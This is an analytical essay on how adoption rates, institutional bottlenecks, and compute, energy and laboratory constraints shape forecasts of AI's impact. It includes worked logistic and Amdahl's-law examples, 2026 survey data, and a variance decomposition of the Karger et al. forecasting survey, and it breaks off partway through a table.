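Early adoption depends on people learning new habits, and access alone does not produce them. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor insist that "deployment is not diffusion". ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but had apparently only doubled that a year later. Nearly a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. That last figure is weaker evidence for slow habits than it looks, because most people needed a better product rather than years to adjust, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically.

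Adaptation is the least predictable stage because many people have to agree to it. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay does. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation or other outside constraints still slow the steps that hold up the work. They think competition can cancel out the gains in law and science. If both sides in a lawsuit draft documents faster, for example, they may draft more of them.

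### The adoption curve

A common way to describe how a technology spreads is the logistic curve:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = rF\left(1 - \frac{F}{M}\right), \qquad F(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_{50})}}$$

$F$ is the share of people or firms using the technology at time $t$, and $M$ is the ceiling, the share that will ever use it. The rate $r$ sets the speed, and $t_{50}$ is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. Growth starts slowly because potential users have few existing users to learn from. It is fastest at $t_{50}$, then slows as fewer potential users remain. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes $2\ln 9 / r$ years, or about $4.4/r$.

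Suppose two forecasters agree that AI able to do most office work will exist at the start of 2030, and that 1% of its eventual users will adopt it at once. One expects adoption to take 5 years to rise from 10% to 90% of those users ($r = 0.88$), and the other expects it to take 30 years ($r = 0.15$).

| Share of eventual users | 5-year spread | 30-year spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2030 | 2030 |
| 10% | 2032 | 2046 |
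| 50% | 2035 | 2061 |
| 90% | 2037 | 2076 |

If "impact" means that half of the eventual users have adopted the technology, the impact dates are 26 years apart although the capability date is the same. For the forecaster who expects slow adoption, moving the capability date five years earlier only moves the impact date from 2061 to 2056. Changing the definition of impact has a much larger effect, since lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% brings that date forward by 15 years. On the fast curve, the same change brings the impact date forward by two and a half years.

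### Slow spread and learning from use

This example gives no reason to move the capability date. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three beliefs that many people in AI safety hold together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that the world will change radically very soon after that. Slow adoption counts only against the third belief.

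Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also contains an argument that does imply a later capability date. They argue that nobody can finish broadly capable AI inside a laboratory, because developers need feedback from its use in the world. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary in the newsletter Second Thoughts, treats this as the main contrast with *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, developers learn what to fix only after people have used the current version, so each generation of AI has to wait until the previous one has spread.

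Slow adoption could delay broadly capable AI by many years. For example, if it is four rounds of release, use and retraining away, it would arrive in 4 years with one-year rounds and in 20 years with five-year rounds. Faster research would shorten only the laboratory part of each round.

Narayanan seems to hold this view about AGI as well as about particular products. According to a reader's comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he told an interviewer that AGI would take longer than people expect and would come only after extensive use of AI in the real world. He reportedly added that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. The comment's summary includes no exact test for such an assistant, so people could now disagree about whether one arrived by that deadline.

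The AI Futures Project replies with the example of a teenager, who learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It argues that self-driving cars have needed decades because current AI learns inefficiently from data. The group sees no reason why future AI should not learn as efficiently as people, or more so. It therefore treats data efficiency as a parameter to estimate, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a limit on speed.

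The comparison overstates how efficiently the teenager learns, because the teenager has already spent some sixteen years watching how people and objects move. Even an efficient learner cannot extract facts that nobody has recorded. But a new employee picks up an office's unwritten habits in a few months, and an AI that learned as well could do so in thousands of offices at once. It would still have to learn from use, but each round would take only months. The need for feedback from use therefore supports a late capability date only if the rounds are long. Long rounds are most plausible where mistakes are dangerous or where the result of an action takes years to appear.

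### AI that speeds its own adoption

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption looks at the wrong users. Their essay draws on a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. The essay also describes a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, that missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The AI Futures Project answers that the most aggressive adopters will determine the pace, and that hospitals are among the most cautious. It adds that doctors started using ChatGPT without asking hospital managers, who were still deliberating over sepsis software, and cites a survey in which 76% of respondents had used it for clinical decisions.

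Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey that gives a different impression. A majority of doctors used AI, but many uses were routine, such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys that report 76% and 12% must be measuring different things, so an adoption figure can mislead if it leaves out what people use the AI for.

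Aggressive adopters can set the pace in fields where they can take customers from slower competitors. *Lab vs. Life* cites Uber, which disregarded taxi laws, and suggests that startups or lightly regulated countries could do the same with AI. This is plausible in software or marketing. In medicine, a hospital that let AI treat patients unsupervised would be more likely to lose its license than to put other hospitals out of business.

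The AI Futures Project also thinks that most adopters hardly matter. Its scenario depends on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone, so little delays their use of it. If that use is enough to produce superintelligence, how quickly dentists and insurers adopt AI doesn't affect when it arrives. Slow adoption by ordinary firms would delay it only if the argument about learning from use is right, because otherwise laboratories can continue without them.

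The group's most important objection is that AI may speed its own adoption. Firms had to reorganize around earlier technologies, but a general AI can fit into an existing job, much as a paralegal fits into a law office. More capable AI could also help users redesign factories, and the group expects that a laboratory with superintelligence could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape.

In the logistic equation, this means that $r$ grows as AI improves. If $r$ starts at the slow forecaster's value in 2030 and doubles every five years, use reaches half its ceiling in 2042, instead of 2061 with a constant $r$. A forecaster could therefore accept every historical example of slow adoption and still expect AI to spread much faster, provided that AI's improvement loosens the constraints that set $r$.

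Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it will, because they think many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems". They doubt that self-improvement will lead to superintelligence for the same reason. An AI can draft a new law in a minute, but a legislature still has to pass it, and somebody has to answer for any harm it does. They do concede that diffusion has become slightly faster, because a new AI feature reaches its users at once, whereas households in the 1990s waited years for computers and internet connections to become affordable.

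The words "should be" show that part of their argument is a recommendation. *Lab vs. Life* reduces the position to one prediction, that there is no fast path to AI general enough to depart from the pattern of past technologies, and one choice, that people will remain cautious. If firms and governments become less cautious as AI becomes more tempting, adoption will be faster than the essay predicts even if its account of past technologies is correct. The AI Futures Project's case also has a gap, because its account of how red tape disappears starts from a laboratory that already has superintelligence. That account won't persuade anyone who doubts that laboratories will get that far.

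### Use at work in 2026

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that 25.0% of American establishments used AI, the latest figure from the Census Bureau's business survey in December. That was 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, gave a figure of 3.7% for September 2023, but the two numbers are not from one series because the bureau changed its question. Until late 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods and services, and about 10% said yes. In November it began asking about AI used in any business function, and the new wording raised the figure to about 18%.

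In August 2025, 45% of employees polled by Gallup said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 23% at least a few times a week and 10% daily, as Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises*. A year later, the shares were 53%, 32% and 16%, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

Fitting a logistic curve to each pair of figures gives a rough speed of adoption. If everyone eventually uses AI, the speed $r$ is the yearly change in $\ln\left(F/(1-F)\right)$, and dividing 4.4 by $r$ gives the number of years adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90%.

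| Who uses AI | 2025 | 2026 | Implied time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, at least a few times a year | 45% | 53% | 14 years |
| Employees, at least a few times a week | 23% | 32% | 10 years |
| Employees, daily | 10% | 16% | 8 years |
| Business establishments | about 18% | 25% | 11 years |

These speeds fall between the 5-year and 30-year cases. They are very uncertain because two data points don't determine a curve and nobody knows the level at which adoption will stop. If only 60% of employees will ever use AI at work, the first row implies less than 5 years, because adoption would be nearly complete. The pace also changes within a year. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the Census figure for early May as 19.8%, so most of the year's growth came after that.

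More importantly, the table counts anyone who uses AI at all, while the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect are mostly for adaptation. The evidence on adaptation favors them so far. Gallup found in May that among employees whose organizations had introduced AI, 65% thought it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. In November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in how they collaborated or in their mental effort.

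Managers give similar answers about whole companies. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69% of their firms, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

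In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organization's operating profit to it, about the same share as a year before. About 6% were "high performers", who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its effect as significant. Their organizations tended to redesign whole workflows around AI, while others added it to existing ones.

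Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this pattern, but McKinsey's survey does not show whether redesigning the work raised profits or whether thriving companies could better afford to redesign it. As Benaich points out, the 37% is also self-reported, with no estimate of what earnings would have been without AI. Profits can also understate AI's impact. If every company in an industry becomes more productive, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

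A flat profit share has at least two possible explanations. Firms may be slow to reorganize around AI that is already good enough, or the AI may not yet be good enough to justify reorganizing. In the first case, better models will change little for years, and in the second they could change a lot quickly. None of these surveys distinguishes between these explanations.

The AI Futures Project could accept all these numbers, since a survey of ordinary firms contains little information about AI laboratories or armies. The group also objects to measuring importance by hours of use, because Amazon is important even though the average person spends only a few minutes a week on it. The group's claim that AI will speed its own adoption is about systems more capable than those respondents were using in 2026. The figures are evidence against the expectation that AI at its present level would remake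 the average company within a year or two.

### Fast capabilities and slow institutions

In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and the researcher Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of societal transformation to depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in capabilities.

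The three authors place their view on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential and the other for how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. Heads of AI companies who predict a century of progress in a few years score high on potential and low on bottlenecks. People who want to fit AI into existing professions and rules score low on potential and high on bottlenecks. The three authors place themselves high on both, where they find few others.

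In their 2025 guide, Kapoor and Narayanan described the field as nowhere close to AI self-improvement, but they now plan to measure progress toward it to get early warning of its effects. They still expect less from it than the AI Futures Project does, because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That test predates GPT-6 Astra, and they intend to repeat it with newer models. If the gap persists, it would be a reason to forecast later dates for AI capabilities as well as for their impact.

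Kapoor and colleagues' view of bottlenecks also leaves room for faster change than "decades" suggests. Some people predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and skeptics reply that clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues think the skeptics have identified the right bottleneck but should also ask whether drug testing could become faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation or by rethinking how regulators work. To the extent that it could, the date when patients benefit depends on what governments choose to reform, so a forecaster has to predict that too.

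## Limits set by chips, power, experiments and biology

Some physical limits would remain even if every institution welcomed AI. Governments can simplify the rules for a drug trial, but reform can't make cells divide faster or get a power line built in a week. Forecasters disagree about how much of the work is subject to these limits and whether a more capable AI could find a way around them.

### Amdahl's law

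The basic arithmetic of a bottleneck comes from computer engineering. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that several processors can share. Suppose that a share $s$ of a job's time is fixed, and that AI does the rest $k$ times as fast. A job that used to take one year now takes $s + (1-s)/k$ years, so the total speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

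As $k$ grows without limit, $S$ approaches $1/s$.

| Fixed share of the work | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a tenth of the work can't be sped up ($s = 0.1$), even infinitely fast AI makes the whole job only ten times as fast. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, assumes that every result needs the same slow steps as before and that nothing can substitute for the scarce input. AI could lower $s$ by finding ways to skip slow steps, and much of the dispute about bottlenecks is about whether it will.

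Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones and Lukas Althoff applied similar reasoning to whole fields of science in the study behind Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026). They classified about 207,000 research sessions with Claude and estimated how much AI could raise research output on a constant budget. If AI did every non-physical step, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in some fields, such as statistics and computing, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). In biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time, it would rise three- to fourfold. With current AI and wide adoption, the estimates are 2.02-fold for statistics and 1.41-fold for chemistry.

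Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 2.5 times when 40% of the work cannot be sped up. The study's figure may be higher because it holds the budget constant instead of the hours, and an hour at the bench may cost less than an hour of analysis. The study presents its numbers as scenarios that depend on assumptions, not as forecasts, as 박정환 notes in a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). The summary also reports that gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but accounts for only about 12% of Claude sessions, which suggests that AI has so far helped least with this task.

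### How growth in computing power becomes a date

A forecast based on computing power needs two numbers. One is $N$, how many times today's effective compute the event requires, and the other is $g$, the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The waiting time is then

$$T = \frac{\ln N}{\ln g}$$

Effective compute grows because companies spend more, each dollar buys more computing, and better software uses that computing more efficiently. Suppose the event needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. The growth rates below are invented to illustrate how a shortage can delay the event.

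| Yearly growth in spending, hardware and software | Combined growth | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1.4 × 3 | 8.4 | 4.3 years |
| Spending stays level: 1 × 1.4 × 3 | 4.2 | 6.4 years |
| Software also slows, for lack of chips for experiments: 1 × 1.4 × 2 | 2.8 | 8.9 years |

A one-off shortage delays the date much less than slower growth does. In the first row, a company that has half the chips it planned for reaches the goal only four months late. Shortages therefore add years to a date only if they persist and hold down the growth rate.

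Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy, calculates the growth rate instead of assuming it. Investment buys chips and pays for hardware and software research, which raises effective compute. More effective compute lets AI automate a larger share of work tasks and provides more "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do. Automation raises economic output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. This feedback loop runs through investment and would continue even if AI did no AI research.

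*The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) reports the model's forecast of full automation in 2034, with world output ten times as large by then. Output would have to grow by an average of about 29% a year from 2025, compared with roughly 3% in recent years. Cunningham contrasts this forecast with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add 0.06% a year, which effectively assumes that AI gets no better. Much of the gap between the two forecasts therefore comes from disagreement about whether more compute will keep improving AI.

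The 2034 date depends on some generous assumptions. GATE assumes that investment follows the path that would be best for a representative household, with full knowledge of what each level of compute will deliver. Real investors lack that knowledge, and the model has an optional setting in which their doubts reduce investment and slow automation. The model also leaves out data as a separate input and applies the same simple rule to manual and cognitive tasks, so being physical does not make a task harder to automate.

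GATE includes physical constraints. Energy is limited, and adjustment costs make rapid expansion expensive. In a model like this, a shortage that reduces compute also reduces automation, which leaves less output to invest in the next round.

### The brain as a yardstick

GATE's rule for linking compute to tasks draws partly on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra on "biological anchors". The name refers to her use of the brain to estimate $N$, the computing power needed to train a transformative AI, and not to slow experiments in biology.

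Cotra started from a rough figure of $10^{15}$ calculations per second for a human brain. A person reaches adulthood after roughly $10^9$ seconds, so if AI learned as efficiently as a person, training would take about $10^{24}$ calculations. If AI had to repeat the work of evolution, training would take about $10^{41}$. Other estimates, based on how much training a neural network of about the brain's size might need, fell in between. Cotra weighted the estimates, projected when somebody could afford a training run of each size, and got a median of about 2050. She later moved it to 2040.

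The estimates spanned a factor of $10^{17}$, which would take 18 years to cover at the growth rate in the first row of the table above and 38 years at the rate in the last. Developers passed the lowest estimate in the early 2020s without producing an AI equal to an adult, so at least that estimate was too low.

Forecasters now rely mostly on measurements of AI itself, such as time horizons, coding uplift and the pace of research inside AI companies. These methods still require a guess about what level of performance is enough, but it is a smaller guess than how the brain compares with a chip. GATE keeps the older structure, with a compute requirement for full automation that users can set.

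### The supply of chips and electricity

Other inputs are currently scarcer than money. Five technology companies now invest more, largely in data centers, than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) by the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. The trade publication Modern Power Systems reported that the five companies' spending would rise by a further 75% in 2026.

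The IEA has hardly changed its central projection since 2025. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, with use by AI-focused data centers tripling. The agency thinks bottlenecks have made faster near-term growth less likely. Its World Energy Outlook of November 2026 has a similar figure of 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. According to that report, planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what their grids can now support, and developers will not build them all.

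Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year. Computing can grow faster than that, because newer chips do more with each kilowatt-hour. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, AI's electricity supply would allow about 75% more computing each year. In the first row of the table, spending and hardware together are assumed to multiply computing by 2.8 a year. Replacing 2.8 with 1.75 lengthens the waiting time from 4.3 years to 5.6.

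The delay is modest for a shortage that looks severe, partly because the example assumes software keeps improving at the same pace. The example may also overstate the delay for the leading companies, which can outbid others for a larger share of the world's chips and power.

The IEA's slides show the bottlenecks on a timeline of several years: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Relieving one bottleneck may only shift the delay to another. Some American developers avoid waiting for the grid by generating their own power from gas, and Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* gives an IEA estimate of 15 to 27 gigawatts of such capacity worldwide by 2030. Running all the time, those plants could cover a quarter to half of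 the projected increase in data center demand. But orders for turbines to power data centers rose 70% in 2025, and turbines are now scarce too.

More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for grid connections around the world, including solar farms, batteries and data centers. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that new grid technology and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term. The agency also thinks investment in relieving the bottlenecks could push demand above its projection in the longer run. The shortages therefore seem more likely to delay growth by some years than to stop it, which would fit a forecast that moves from 2030 to 2033 better than one that moves to 2070.

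### Delays that intelligence can and cannot shorten

Some experiments have to come one after another because each depends on the result of the last. If a project needs eight rounds of animal tests and each takes three months, it lasts at least two years. Ten laboratories can run ten such projects at once, but they can't finish one in a tenth of the time. An AI that plans each round instantly eliminates only the pauses between rounds. To shorten the project further, it has to learn enough from each round to need fewer of them.

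A computer can check a mathematical proof almost as soon as AI writes it, so AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that work. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes each test in biomedicine as slow, costly and only partly informative. AI's recent successes in mathematics are therefore weak evidence about how fast it will speed up medicine.

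Amodei, who worked in biology before AI, describes the usual delays in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024.

| Delay | Usual length | What better AI could reduce | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell cultures and chemical reactions | Days or weeks | The number of failed rounds | Time to grow and react |
| Animal studies | Months or more | The number of studies, if cell tests or simulations predict their results | Time for an effect to appear |
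| Clinical trials | Years, or decades for long-term outcomes | The number of patients, and some of the paperwork | Time to follow the patients |

Clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. Let $d$ be the average benefit of a drug, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that benefit, at the usual 5% level of significance, needs about $16/d^2$ patients in each group. That is 400 per group for a drug with $d = 0.2$ but 25 for a drug four times as effective, and researchers can recruit 25 patients much sooner.

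Amodei relies on this point when he argues that better drugs would get through trials faster, and cites the mRNA COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. But a smaller trial is not always shorter. If a drug is supposed to prevent dementia 15 years from now, researchers have to wait 15 years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome. AI might find such a sign, but researchers would need long-term data to trust it.

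Earlier in the process, AI already reduces the number of failures. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%, so a laboratory would test about three to five designs per success instead of seven to ten. Since a laboratory can test many designs in one batch, this probably saves more money than time. The larger saving is in the design work, which used to take a specialist weeks or months per target.

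Robots can remove the pauses between steps. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) describes how researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden connected language models to a robot laboratory that studies brewer's yeast. The system proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and interprets the results with little human help. Yeast is an easy case because it doubles in a couple of hours. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automation so far works mostly for some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

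### Amodei's argument about returns to intelligence

Amodei thinks that powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He reaches this figure by asking how much extra intelligence would speed up biology when other inputs stay scarce. An air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots, and he asks when biology would similarly gain little from more intelligence.

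Dario Amodei argues that the time experiments take isn't the main limit on progress in biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck or long experiments. Many could have come years sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Many of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel. Amodei concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

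He is open to a thousand years of progress in a decade but very skeptical of a hundred years in one year, because some experiments need several tries in sequence, and each try takes time. In his model, parallel work can increase the amount of progress almost without limit, but the first results still take years.

People who expect slower progress can question the tenfold figure itself. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up requires that the part of the work AI can't speed up be at most 10%. The study from Amodei's own company puts physical work at about 40% of researchers' time in laboratory sciences, and estimates three to four times the output. The two estimates differ mainly because the study assumes people will keep doing the physical work by hand, whereas Amodei expects AI to shrink that 40% by directing robots and inventing better methods.

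More brilliant biologists might also have saved less time on CRISPR than Amodei supposes, because some of the 25 years may have been spent waiting for other advances, such as cheap DNA sequencing. It is easy to see in hindsight which old observation mattered. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, adds approvals, hiring and peer review to the delays, though these belong with the slow institutions that Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

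Someone who expects faster progress could argue that a mind much better than a human one might learn more from each experiment and so need fewer tries, though nobody knows how few. AlphaFold now predicts in minutes many protein structures that would once have taken months to determine in a laboratory. But it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. For most of what happens inside a living body, no data of that quality exists yet, so AI would first have to direct the experiments that produce it.

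### A 21-hour discovery and a growing backlog

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten working years if an agent works at a person's pace. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the enzyme system's function was still unknown in early October.

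The search needed only data that other people had already collected, but to learn what the enzymes do, biologists have to make them, put them into cells and see what happens. A few weeks without an answer is normal for such work, so we can't infer much from this case about how long the laboratory stage will take. Still, the process has become lopsided, since the search took less than a day and the wait for laboratory results will last at least weeks.

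Even the 21-hour figure is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. The Irish Times also covered his claim in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't see them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, the 21 hours leave out part of the work behind the discovery.

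A survey suggests that the same imbalance is common. *AI in Science* (2026), by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

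Seven hours is 17.5% of a 40-hour week. If scientists spread the saved time over their work in the usual proportions, they would get about 1.2 times as much done. Checking reduces this gain. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it verifying what the AI produced. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and they judged their own productivity.

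If AI speeds up ideas but not tests, the backlog of untested ideas should grow, but the extra ideas may still be useful. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year, and one turns out to be right. If it picks hypotheses at random, doubling the supply changes nothing. If AI can also identify promising ones, so that a quarter of those tested are right, the laboratory averages two and a half discoveries a year with the same equipment. Claude's protein designs improved the success rate by about that much. For most other kinds of hypothesis, nobody has yet measured whether AI chooses well.

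### Limits on capability and limits on effects

Shortages of chips and electricity can delay capability, because developers need both to train models and test ideas. They can also delay the effects, because the same chips run the finished models for users. If a company short of chips protects its training runs and limits customers' use, the capability date stays the same and the impact date moves later. A forecaster who reads about chipmakers' full order books and queues for grid connections therefore can't tell which date to move without a view on how companies will divide their supply between development and users.

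Clinical trials delay only the effects, on almost any definition of the event, as they do for Isomorphic Labs' drugs.

Whether laboratory experiments could delay an AI milestone depends on how the milestone is defined. They can't delay the Superhuman AI Researcher, which works on software, or a system that passes Hassabis's Einstein Test, which uses only what people knew in 1911. They might delay an AI that has to outdo top experts at virtually every cognitive task, because one such task is predicting how a patient's liver will respond to a new molecule, and an AI may be unable to learn that from existing measurements. This is one form of Tadepalli's objection that the last step to superintelligence will have to wait for data from outside the AI laboratory. But human experts can't make such predictions reliably either. If beating them only means planning better experiments than they do, an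 AI could meet the definition before running any, and the experiments would delay only its later discoveries.

Amodei's essay counts the years of progress in biology from when powerful AI exists, so that forecast is separate from his date for powerful AI. Someone could accept his date but replace his tenfold speed-up with a threefold one, the low end of Anthropic's scenario for laboratory sciences. Fifty years of progress in biology would then take almost 17 years instead of 5.

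## How much of the gap comes from mechanisms

Self-improvement, slow adoption and bottlenecks can each move a date by decades, but that doesn't show which of them forecasters disagree about. Finding out requires asking the same people for the parts of their forecasts as well as the totals. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this for the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asking what AI will be able to do and, separately, what growth and employment will look like if it has those abilities. Their study is the best direct measurement so far of where forecasts of AI's effects diverge.

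### A survey in two steps

The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (generalists with a verified record of accurate short-run forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. The researchers had contacted 4,866 experts, so those who finished were a small and perhaps unusual share. To correct for this, the researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to match the people they had invited.

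Respondents read three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030 and gave each a probability. They then forecast the economy, both overall and under each scenario.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Their median forecast of yearly growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
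| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; robotaxis that can drive anywhere people can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% | 3.3% |

In the scenarios, AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person, and according to the instructions, people might not use the ability until later. The scenarios therefore concern AI's capability rather than its impact, which is the subject of the growth forecasts.

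Economists disagreed about how likely the scenarios were and about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. The middle half of their probabilities for the slow scenario ranged from 16.8% to 60%. When they all assumed the rapid scenario, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ranged from 2.9% to 4.5% a year. Comparing the two disagreements takes some algebra because one is measured in probabilities and the other in growth rates.

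### The law of total variance

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. If outcomes $Y$ fall into groups $G$, the variance is the average variance inside the groups plus the variance of the group averages:

$$V[Y] = E\big[V[Y \mid G]\big] + V\big[E[Y \mid G]\big]$$

In each group, the average of $Y^2$ equals the variance of $Y$ plus the square of its mean. Averaging this over the groups and subtracting $(E[Y])^2$ leaves the two terms on the right.

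A growth rate can be drawn from the whole survey by choosing a forecaster $I$ at random, then a scenario according to that forecaster's probabilities, then a growth rate from that forecaster's distribution for the scenario. The variable $R$ is 1 if the scenario is rapid and 0 if it is slow or moderate. The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios because they had asked for a range of outcomes only overall and in the rapid scenario, and had to infer the range for the other two combined.

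Grouping by scenario, and then by forecaster inside each scenario, gives

$$V[Y] = E\big[V[Y \mid R, I]\big] + E\big[V(E[Y \mid R, I] \mid R)\big] + V\big[E[Y \mid R]\big]$$

The first term is the forecasters' own uncertainty within scenarios. The second is their disagreement within scenarios, which arises when people assume the same AI but expect different growth. The third comes from the difference between scenarios, and the law divides it once more. Let $\Delta$ be average growth in the rapid scenario minus average growth otherwise, and let $p_I$ be the probability that forecaster $I$ gives to the rapid scenario. Then

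$$V\big[E[Y \mid R]\big] = \Delta^2\, E\big[p_I(1-p_I)\big] + \Delta^2\, V[p_I]$$

Here the first part is each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will come, and the second is disagreement about it.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters, whose standard deviations follow the ± signs.

| | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
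|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% ± 0.9 | 2.0% ± 0.6 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% ± 0.9 | 2.4% ± 0.6 |

The average probability of the rapid scenario is 25%. A's probability is four times B's, so four fifths of the rapid draws come from A, which makes average growth in that scenario 7.6%. Only two fifths of the other draws come from A, and average growth in those is 2.24%. The difference $\Delta$ between the two averages is 5.36 points, and its square is 28.7.

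| Source of variance | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within scenarios | 0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.36 | 0.47 | 7.8% |
| Disagreement within scenarios | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.038 | 0.19 | 3.1% |
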